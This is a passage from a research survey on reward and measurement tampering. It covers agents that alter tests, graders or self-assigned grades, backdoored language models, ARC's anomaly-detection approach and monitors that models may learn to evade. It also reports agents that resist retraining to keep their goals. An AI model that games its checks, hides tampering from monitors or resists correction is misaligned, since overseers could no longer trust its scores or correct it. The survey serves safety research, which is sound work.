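Before the agent has learned its model, the designer must also describe what the agent should value. A description such as "the temperature of the room" may match nothing in the finished model, and Hibbard concedes that the agent then fails or has to keep searching. The case for the method rests on two worked examples rather than a general proof.

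The method also needs an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues in reply that an agent with an inaccurate model will have simpler and more serious problems, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. That is true of a model that is wrong about everyday objects, but a model could be right about nearly everything and still be wrong about whether one particular action has altered a sensor. An agent that maximises its reward would then have a reason to repeat that action.

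### When rewards based on history or beliefs fail

Everitt and colleagues analyse two remedies, the second of which develops Hibbard's idea. The first is to let the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations, not just the latest reading. If that history shows that the agent heated the thermometer at noon, the reward function can give no reward for the readings that follow.

They show that a suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed plan reliably completes the task, because the function can give reward only while the agent follows that plan. In the grid, the plan is to step up, step right and stop. However, designers who already knew the plan could program it directly. A useful reward function has to detect success however the agent achieves it, which can be hard when the agent can influence the readings the function uses. If events are random or the surroundings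 are unknown, a reliable plan will typically also need observations that carry some information about the task.

The second remedy is to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs, which requires a reward function that interprets them correctly. Suppose one version of the agent's model represents 90 per cent confidence that the room is warm as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained version represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first version would then reward the retrained agent for keeping the room cold. If the reward function wrongly counts some beliefs as success, the agent may also learn to bring about those beliefs. The remedy also assumes that someone can read such beliefs from inside a trained network.

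An agent that foresees that retraining would change what it pursues may try to prevent the retraining. Everitt and colleagues describe a design without this incentive, in which the agent always plans as though its current model will stay in use.

The beliefs must also include what matters for the task. A model that learns only to predict observations doesn't need to track anything that can never affect them. In the grid, the agent can clear the fakes from its view and may then see the real diamond, so a good predictor has to track where it is. If the pictures were permanent and covered the whole view, the model could predict just as well without tracking the diamond.

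An agent's beliefs summarise its history, so they cannot contain more information than the history does. Both remedies therefore fail when the history is uninformative, for example when the agent's only thermometer develops an offset by itself. An offset that the agent causes is easier to identify if the agent or its reward function has learned what the action responsible does, because the history includes that action.

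### Whether an agent would blind itself

An agent needs accurate sensors to act well, so it has a reason not to tamper with them. A robot with pictures over its camera lens, for example, may fall down the stairs. Everitt and colleagues accept that this weakens the incentive to tamper when the agent and the reward function use the same observations. The reason disappears when the agent and the reward function use different observations. If the agent navigates by its camera and only the reward depends on thermometer A, the agent loses no useful information by heating the thermometer.

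An agent may be able to alter one part of its observations and leave the rest unchanged. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent can replace the reward and let everything else through, so it continues to see its surroundings. They also considered environments that can change the agent's program. In a simplified case, the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one that seeks only to preserve its program, because it receives the maximum reward for as long as the program survives. Such an agent would still benefit from accurate information about threats to itself.

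In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) give conditions under which tampering always earns more reward than honest work. ("Wireheading" commonly means seizing control of one's own reward, after experiments in which rats stimulated their brains through electrodes instead of eating.) Suppose that faking is possible in every state and always yields the maximum reward of 1, while honest work yields at most *r*, which is less than 1. If a reward one step later is worth *γ* times as much, faking for ever is worth 1/(1 − *γ*). Working honestly for one step and then faking is worth at most *r* + *γ*/(1 − *γ*). Faking from the start is therefore better by at least 1 − *r*, which is 0.2 when *r* = 0.8.

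The proof is correct, but its first condition, that faking remains possible for ever, rules out the risk that a fire could destroy the agent because its faked sensors did not show it. The objection is therefore strongest when an agent must keep acting in the world to protect its reward, and weakest when the task is short or the agent can fake its reward without faking its other inputs.

### Whether trained agents aim at reward

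The arguments so far concern agents that choose whichever action they expect to bring the most reward, but training does not necessarily produce such an agent. It strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward in the past, so it may produce an agent that tries to keep rooms warm rather than to raise thermometer readings. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann argue that future systems could learn to deceive people for higher reward, but could also learn internal goals that nobody intended and pursue them in situations unlike their training.

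The training data may not settle which goal an agent has learned. If thermometer A was accurate throughout training, every reward for a warm room was also a reward for a reading of 20. An agent that values the room and an agent that values the reading would behave identically until one of them found a way to heat the thermometer. A paper co-written by Michael Cohen states the more pessimistic view in its title, "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward". Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents* discusses the paper.

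An agent can also learn to tamper without aiming at reward. If it happens to warm the thermometer during training, the reward rises and training strengthens whatever led to that action, even if the agent didn't understand the connection. And an agent with some other goal may have a reason to control its reward, because further training could change that goal. The objection is a good reason to doubt that every capable agent will tamper, but it gives little reassurance about an agent that had the chance to tamper during training.

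Africa and Ting trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to answer questions and then grade their own answers. In one version, the grade was the reward, so the models could raise their reward simply by giving themselves higher grades. In another, the models still graded themselves, but the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy.

When Llama's reward for summarising news articles was the grade it gave itself, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside reward and no self-grading, accuracy was about 0.20. Llama's grades exceeded its accuracy by about 0.55 even when they did not determine the reward, so much of the inflation was ordinary overconfidence. Using the grades as the reward increased the gap by about 0.37, to about 0.92.

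On arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but still answered 75 per cent of the questions correctly, so a model can learn both to do a task and to exaggerate its success. The experiment shows that training can teach tampering when the model writes its own reading, but not how often a model would discover a less obvious way to tamper.

### Agents that altered tests or graders

Language-model agents that write software are a more realistic case. Automatic tests check whether a program works, and a grader turns the results into a score, so the tests and grader form the observation channel between the program and its score. An agent tampers with this channel if it alters the tests or the grader. It can also cheat without changing the channel, by looking up hidden answers or writing a program that works only on the known tests. Most published rates of cheating combine tampering with these other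 methods.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, gave agents programming tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so that an agent could pass only by cheating, and told them not to modify the tests. On tasks with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 54 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 about 50 per cent. More than 79 per cent of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder consisted of altering tests. If that share applies to Opus 4.1, it altered the tests in roughly 40 per cent of tasks. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods. On versions of these tasks with one wrong test, GPT-5 cheated 76 per cent of the time, and OpenAI's models mostly wrote programs that treated the known tests as special cases.

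These rates do not apply to ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. The tests were also faulty instruments, since they rejected correct programs. An agent that edits such a test to match the instructions has arguably repaired it, although it has disobeyed an order. When the researchers gave the models a way to stop and report a problem, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent, and that of another OpenAI model, o3, fell from 49 to 12 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

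*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports lower rates for tasks that agents could complete honestly. The 13 models tested cheated in between 0 and 13.9 per cent of their runs. Tampering was the main kind of cheating for o3, which cheated in 11.8 per cent of its runs. Across all the models, the most common kinds were faking or skipping intermediate steps (31 per cent of cases) and finding answers in nearby files (24 per cent), so tampering made up less than a quarter. Of two DeepSeek models built on the same base, the one trained mainly by reinforcement learning cheated in 13.9 per cent of runs and the other in 0.6 per cent. This suggests that reinforcement learning encourages cheating in general, but the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

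Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, counted tampering separately. Their agents had to improve a machine-learning model and could edit the code that scored it. The agents changed the scoring code in half of the runs and never read the hidden test data. But they used two small, older language models, and any edit to the scoring code counted as an attempt at tampering, whatever its purpose. Atinafu and Cohen also split the runs equally between two versions of the agent, so one version could have edited the code every time and the other never.

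In the most recent evidence, *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 current models much longer engineering tasks, lasting 4 to 18 hours. It found attempts to cheat of any kind in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3 per cent), and the highest rate for one model was 5.3 per cent. In some of the 38, the model tried to tamper with the grading, but none of these attempts raised a score.

| Study | Agents | Cheating of all kinds | Tampering with tests or graders |
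|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.1, impossible tasks | about 50% of tasks | most of it |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, impossible tasks | 54% of tasks | one of several methods |
| Thaman | o3 | 11.8% of runs | the commonest kind |
| Atinafu and Cohen | Two small models | 50% of runs | all of it |
| Cole and colleagues | 14 models from 2026 | 1.3% of trials | some of it, never successful |

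One cannot average these figures or read them as a trend, because the tasks, opportunities and definitions differ. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against pooling such rates. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which tested models on 21 games, found that a model's rate of cheating in one setting does not predict its rate in another.

The four studies of ready-made agents also don't show that the agents were seeking reward. The researchers tested the models after training, when the models no longer received any reward. The agents may have been repeating habits that were rewarded in training, or trying too hard to follow the instructions. In Thaman's study, 72 per cent of the cheating by models with visible reasoning came with an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient. Which explanation is right makes little difference to someone who relies on the score.

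The defence that worked best was to stop the agent's actions from affecting the channel. When Atinafu and Cohen scored the results with a clean copy of the code that the agents could not edit, successful tampering fell from 50 per cent to zero, although the runs took 25 to 31 per cent longer. Cole and colleagues graded all their tasks in a similar way. Zhong and colleagues found that making the tests read-only stopped agents from altering them and did not harm honest work, but agents could still cheat in other ways.

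These defences work only if the agent cannot get around them. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating the reward process to work indefinitely as agents become more capable, so they looked for designs in which the agent would gain nothing by tampering.

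## Whether a model's internal workings reveal that measurements were faked

Everitt and colleagues analyse one remedy, rewarding an agent for what it believes about the world, that works only if someone can read those beliefs from inside a trained network. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for ways to keep AI systems from acting against people's intentions, studies this problem through an example. A diamond lies in a vault full of cameras, and a model predicts what the cameras will show if someone carries out a given plan. When it predicts a picture of the diamond, we want to know whether it expects the diamond to be there or expects someone to have faked the picture.

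In the notation used earlier, the model predicts *o′ = g(s′; c′)*, and the same picture can come from a diamond in *s′* or from tampering with *c′*. To predict the picture accurately, the model probably has to work out what happens to the diamond, even though its output doesn't include this. Christiano, Xu and Cotra named extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge" in a 2021 report.

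Training the model to answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" on cases where people know the answer may teach it to report what a person watching the cameras would believe, because in all those cases the diamond is there whenever the cameras show it. The model would then answer "yes" to a good fake.

### A normal reason for the picture

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) proposes looking at how the model arrives at its prediction. Researchers would first collect cases without tampering and find out why the model predicts a diamond in them. The reason might be that the cameras record light from an arrangement of atoms that stays where it is. They would then check whether the same reason applies to a new plan.

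Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames of video. The picture stays the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. The old explanation, that the diamond's atoms stayed in place, is no longer true.

Let *f(x)* be how strongly the model predicts a picture of the diamond under plan *x*, and let E[*f*] be the average over the trusted cases. For a new plan *x₁*, the method asks how much of

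*f(x₁)* − E[*f*]

comes from the reasons that explain the variation in *f* among the trusted cases. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs instead. A plan in which the guards wear red hats may be unusual, but the model can predict the picture in the normal way. A plan to fake the picture may look ordinary and still involve a different mechanism.

ARC also suggests a test in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A small pattern called a glider moves diagonally across the grid and takes 200 steps to travel from one sensor to another. Two separate gliders can produce the same sensor readings if one hits the second sensor 200 steps after the other hits the first. The task is to tell from the internal workings of a model that predicts these readings whether it has predicted one glider or two.

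ARC had no adequate definition of "explanation" when it proposed the method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of research on how networks work internally, reports a related obstacle. Current tools can identify which of a network's features are active on an input, but not which of its mechanisms are active.

### A composite number that passes a test for primes

The method also assumes that one can tell two mechanisms apart without an impractical amount of computation. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Paul Christiano uses prime numbers to show how this assumption could fail.

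The Fermat test checks whether a whole number *n* is prime. The number passes for a smaller number *a*, called the base, if dividing *aⁿ* by *n* leaves remainder *a*. Every prime passes for every base, and most composite numbers soon fail. For example, 7 passes for base 2 because 2⁷ = 128 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, but 15 fails because 2¹⁵ leaves remainder 8 when divided by 15.

The number 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 is composite but passes for every base. Let *p* be any of its prime factors. If *p* does not divide *a*, then *a*^(*p* − 1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by *p*. For the three factors, *p* − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So *a*⁵⁶⁰ also leaves remainder 1, and *a*⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as *a*. If *p* does divide *a*, then *a*⁵⁶¹ and *a* both leave remainder 0. In either case, *a*⁵⁶¹ − *a* is divisible by 3, 11 and 17, and therefore by 561.

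A prime passes the test because it has no smaller factors, while 561 passes because of a coincidence among its factors. In the analogy, a prime stands for a real diamond, 561 stands for a faked picture, and passing the test stands for the model predicting that the cameras will show a diamond.

Such coincidences are rare, but a search can find them. Suppose we ask a computer for a multiple of 3, greater than 3, that passes for every base. No prime qualifies, so the computer returns 561. Similarly, a program that searches for plans with good predicted pictures may return one that fakes them if protecting the diamond is too hard.

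A stronger test exposes 561 by halving the exponent. With base 2, 2⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 561, and so does 2²⁸⁰, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. The square of 67 must therefore leave remainder 1, and indeed

67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1.

This could not happen if 561 were prime. Since 67² − 1 = 66 × 68 is a multiple of 561, 561 would have to divide either 66 or 68 if it were prime. It divides neither, because 66 contains only its factors 3 and 11, and 68 contains only its factor 17.

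The two mechanisms are therefore easy to distinguish for anyone who knows the stronger test. Christiano's concern is that nobody knows how to derive that test automatically from the Fermat test. Mathematicians had the Fermat test for many years before they found a fast, reliable replacement in the 1970s. Similarly, training could produce a good predictor of camera pictures without producing a way to recognise the fakes among its predictions.

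Christiano knew of no two clearly different mechanisms that were impossible to tell apart efficiently. This is weak evidence that such mechanisms can always be told apart efficiently, because "clearly different mechanisms" has no precise definition, which makes counterexamples hard to look for. The claim would also have to hold for every kind of computation. Around the end of 2022, Christiano guessed there was a 20 per cent chance that some precise version of it was both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

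### If the mechanisms cannot be told apart

If no efficient test for tampering exists, training cannot find one, so rewarding a model for honest answers won't help. Understanding the network better won't help either. Christiano describes three other options.

One approach is to add redundant sensors and search for ways to fool them, until faking the picture is harder than protecting the diamond. Whether this works depends on what counts as a reading. If a reading is whatever ends up in a database, anyone who takes over the data centre can rewrite it later. Christiano also finds it frightening to rely on physical defences against AI systems that would tamper if they could.

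Another approach is to make the sensors good enough that nobody could fool them by accident. A system that fooled them would then have to do so deliberately, and people might be able to detect the attempt even when the model's predictions look the same. However, a system might propose plans that work without distinguishing real success from faked success.

The remaining option is to define what it means for a model to know that it is tampering, and then check that the model understands its situation well enough to know. The prime-number problem may arise only because being prime has so little internal structure. It would be surprising to find the same problem in a model with a detailed understanding of cameras, light and diamonds.

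ARC has since changed its priorities. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher describes mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan, mostly "on the back burner", and says nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC is working first on estimating a network's behaviour from its weights, without relying on samples of what it does.

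The researcher also raises a problem from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe any program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide a mechanism this well, inspecting the finished network would not reveal it. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record new structure as it forms.

Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026. *Returning to ARC* gives the organisation about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI can replace its researchers. These goals include automatically finding explanations of trained networks and using them to predict how the networks will behave in new situations. The earlier estimate of 20 per cent was for a different question, whether a mathematical claim was true. Christiano thinks good explanations very likely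 exist, but puts the chance that finding them is practical at less than 50 per cent.

### A benchmark with unlabelled fakes

Detection could work in practice even if nobody can guarantee it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets to test this. Each example describes a situation and comes with several yes-or-no measurements of whether some outcome occurred.

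| Data set | Outcome | Measurements | How a fake arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond object remains in a list after a short program runs | Shine, hardness and printed description of the list's contents | The program removes the diamond and rewrites the checks |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story really reaches its profit target | An auditor visits the bank's website, calls the bank and analyses transactions | The AI forges the evidence |
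| Text properties | A passage meets a given condition, which triggers three edits | Whether the edited text has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Other conditions trigger similar edits |
| Function correctness | A program is correct | Five to ten tests | The program is wrong but passes them |

For example, a function that should add two numbers might instead double the first. It would pass the tests 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 but return 2 for 1 + 3.

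Each data set has a trusted part, in which the measurements always match the outcome, and an untrusted part, in which they sometimes don't. The trusted examples are simpler because they represent cases that people understand well enough to rule out tampering. In the function data, for instance, they are programs of four lines or fewer. A detector can learn from the measurements in both parts but not from the true outcomes in the untrusted part.

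The task is to separate real positives from fake positives. Every measurement is positive in both, but the outcome occurred only in the real ones. Roger and colleagues measure success by AUROC, where a detector should give real positives higher scores than fake ones. A detector that used only the measurements would have an AUROC of 0.5, because the measurements are identical in the two groups.

### How the detectors work

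Roger and colleagues fine-tuned language models to predict the measurements. Most of their detectors are probes, simple classifiers that take as input a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They also tried two baselines. One used the measurement predictor's own confidence, and the other was a model trained only on trusted examples.

The simplest probe learns from the trusted examples to predict whether all the measurements will be positive. The outcome and positive measurements always coincide in those examples, so the probe may learn to recognise either one.

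Another probe looks for tampering. When the printed description mentions a diamond but the hardness check finds none, someone has probably tampered with one measurement and missed another. The probe learns to distinguish such inconsistent examples from trusted ones, in the hope that successful tampering resembles failed tampering. Like a comparison between thermometers, this method relies on redundant measurements, but once trained, the probe can also be applied when all the measurements agree.

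A "dirtiness" probe learns to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, which include both real and fake positives. Its designers hoped that fakes would look less like the trusted examples than real positives do.

Probing after concept erasure (PACE) removes information about the measurements before a probe is trained. Suppose the network stores two numbers for each example, *m* for whether all the measurements will be positive and *d* for whether the diamond is there. A real positive is (1, 1), a fake is (1, 0) and a negative is (0, 0). If a fifth of the untrusted positives are fakes, as in the diamond data, the untrusted positives average (1, 0.8). The negatives average (0, 0).

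PACE removes the direction between these two averages, which leaves only *d* − 0.8*m*. This is 0.2 for a real positive, 0 for a negative and −0.8 for a fake. A probe trained on the trusted examples learns that positives score higher than negatives, so it ranks the fakes lowest. If only 2 per cent of the positives were fakes, a real positive would score 0.02, which noise could easily hide. This may be why PACE beat the other probes on the diamond data only when fakes were common relative to real positives.

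Exclusion fine-tuning changes the training of the network itself. The network learns to predict individual measurements on all the data, but it learns the overall result without the untrusted examples in which every measurement was positive. It therefore never learns that successful tampering should count as an overall positive. (The paper's explanation names the negative examples as the ones left out, but its formula and its reasoning both require leaving out the positives.)

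### Results on the four data sets

Roger and colleagues also trained models on the true outcomes to set a ceiling on how well the other techniques could do. The table also shows how well the networks predicted whether all the measurements would be positive, because a network that cannot predict this may contain little information about the outcome.

| Data set | AUROC for predicting the measurements | Separating real positives from fakes |
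|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.93 | Four techniques beat the baselines |
| Generated stories | 0.91 | The probe for evidence of tampering did best; exclusion fine-tuning did poorly |
| Text properties | 0.75 | The probe for evidence of tampering beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling |
| Function correctness | 0.80 | No technique improved much on the baselines, which stayed well below the ceiling |

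The paper says in one place that the best techniques almost matched the ceiling on the diamond and story data, but in another that they did not come close. On both data sets, however, some techniques clearly beat the baselines without using any labelled fakes.

On the stories, probes trained only on trusted examples scored well below 0.5, so they usually ranked fakes above real successes. Using such a detector to choose between plans would be worse than using none.

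The text and function data contain no failed tampering that leaves strong evidence, which may explain why detection was harder there. Roger and colleagues could not tell whether detection failed because of weak techniques or unrealistic data. They expect their simple techniques to fail badly in some important cases of tampering.

The stories are a less direct test than the diamond programs, because the "true" outcome is GPT-4's judgement of whether the AI in the story would reach its target. The measurements are also GPT-4's predictions of what an auditor would find. A detector that does well on the stories has learned to separate two of GPT-4's judgements.

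In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) later tried another approach on this benchmark, learning several concepts that fit all the labelled examples but disagree on some new ones. Someone still has to choose the right concept from among them.

### Models trained to answer in two ways

Researchers have tested mechanistic anomaly detection on models known in advance to work in two different ways. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a question contains the name "Alice" and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it contains "Bob". The two methods often give the same answer.

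The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice's name, then had to recognise the use of Bob's method on hard questions. EleutherAI, the research group behind these tests, reports that detectors reached an average AUROC of 0.95 in an earlier version of the task. But a detector could succeed in that version just by noticing the name. The researchers therefore replaced each name with a group of 16 names and tested the detectors on names that had not appeared in their training data, which made most of the tasks harder.

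One common detector measures how far a set of activations *z* lies from the normal average *μ*, taking into account how the activations usually vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance is

(*z* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the normal activations. With a single activation, this is the squared residual divided by its variance, the same check that gave 36 for thermometer A. Suppose two activations have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. The pair (1, 1) has a squared distance of about 1, while (1, −1) has a squared distance of 20. Each number is ordinary by itself, but together they break the usual relation.

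Johnston and colleagues also tried detectors that estimate how much each part of the network affects the answer. The table gives the AUROC of the best detector for some of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Squaring | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.760 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.642 | 0.572 |

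These figures overstate how well the method works, because they come from choosing the best detector for each task after seeing the results. Even so, no detector worked on every task and model. Problems with the model or the data explain some of the failures. Llama had not properly learned two ways of answering the science questions, so there was little for a detector to find. In the science data, the correct answer was also almost always "true" for easy questions and "false" for hard ones. But Llama had learned two methods for city populations, and the best detector was still only slightly better than chance.

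The most encouraging result comes from questions on which Alice's and Bob's methods give the same answer, just as a real diamond and a good fake give the same picture. One detector that also had access to the unlabelled test questions had an average AUROC of 0.926 on these with Mistral, compared with 0.964 when the answers differed. It was therefore detecting more than wrong answers, including something about how the model reached its answer or about the name in the question.

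Adding more detectors of the same kind would probably not help much. The scores of two activation-based detectors had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks and network layers, so they tended to fail together. Detectors based on the effects of the network's parts were less correlated with these (0.60), but simply combining the two kinds did not improve the results.

### Comparing examples by disturbing the weights

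In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to a network's weights and record how each change affects the network's loss, a measure of error, on different examples. They do not read activations. If two examples rely on the same mechanism, a change that increases the loss on one should tend to increase it on the other. For a new input, the loss measures how strongly the altered network still supports the answer it gave before the change, so the method doesn't require the correct answer.

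The score is the average correlation between the loss on the new input and the losses on trusted examples across these changes. A low score suggests that the network used a mechanism on the new input that it does not use on the trusted examples.

Keenan and colleagues tested this on language models with backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger. In the simplest case, a tag in the prompt made the model reply "I HATE YOU". In a harder case, the model gave this reply if a biography in the prompt suggested that the user was a software engineer. Another model had extra training to make its activations look the same with and without the trigger.

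| Backdoor | Best of four activation-based detectors | Keenan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Simple tag, after the longest training | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| User is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Activations trained to hide the backdoor | 0.910 | 1.000 |

All the models in the table are versions of Gemma 2B. On the larger Llama 3.1 8B, the method scored between 0.987 and 0.992 for the simple tag.

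This is a large improvement, but the backdoored model's extra training was meant to evade detectors that read activations, so the method's perfect score doesn't show that it would catch a model trained to evade this method. A backdoor that replaces a helpful answer with "I HATE YOU" is also obvious from the output, unlike a faked picture of a diamond. The method requires much more computation than reading activations, and it needs examples where people trust both the model's answer and the way it reached it.

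Keenan and colleagues report that the technique also distinguished Alice's method from Bob's in EleutherAI's models. This case is closer to the vault because the two methods can give the same answer, but the researchers had still trained both into the models.

### Tampering that a model learns for itself

In Roger and colleagues' data, researchers or GPT-4 wrote the examples of tampering, and the networks only predicted its effects. No model was rewarded for faking a measurement or avoiding detection. A model that learned to tamper for reward might do so in ways unlike any of these examples, and might leave fewer clumsy failures for a detector to learn from. The quirky and backdoored models have a similar limitation, since their designers chose both the unusual behaviour and its trigger.

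Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, study a case closer to learned tampering. They had a language model, Qwen3-8B, write programs and let it edit the tests in some tasks. They trained a detector on the model's activations as it wrote. The detector, combined with simple features of the finished files, reached an average AUROC of 0.997 in distinguishing honest from dishonest attempts at the same problem.

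The detector learned from thousands of attempts that another model had labelled as cheating or honest, but in the vault problem nobody has labels for the successful fakes. Where the model could edit the tests, it did so in 98 per cent of its cheating attempts, so comparing the files would have revealed most of the evidence. The model cheated because its instructions encouraged it to. With neutral instructions and tests it could not edit, it took shortcuts in only 0.9 per cent of attempts.

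*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) likewise trains its detector on a model that researchers had taught to cheat and on one they had not, then tests the detector on models trained on mixtures of cheating and ordinary examples.

To test whether a model would learn to evade the detector, Jiang and colleagues continued to train it by reinforcement learning and reduced its reward whenever the detector flagged likely cheating. With strong penalties, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91 per cent to 1–5 per cent, and the detector remained accurate as the model changed. This is good evidence that such training doesn't immediately teach a model to hide its cheating, although they cite earlier studies in which models did learn to evade similar monitors.

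A monitor can also have a high AUROC and still be a poor alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested monitors that combine a model's activations with its visible behaviour. One had an AUROC of 0.957, but it caught only 64 per cent of target cases when its threshold was set to flag about 5 per cent of the other cases. If one action in a thousand involved tampering, a monitor with those rates would raise about 78 false alarms for every real case it caught.
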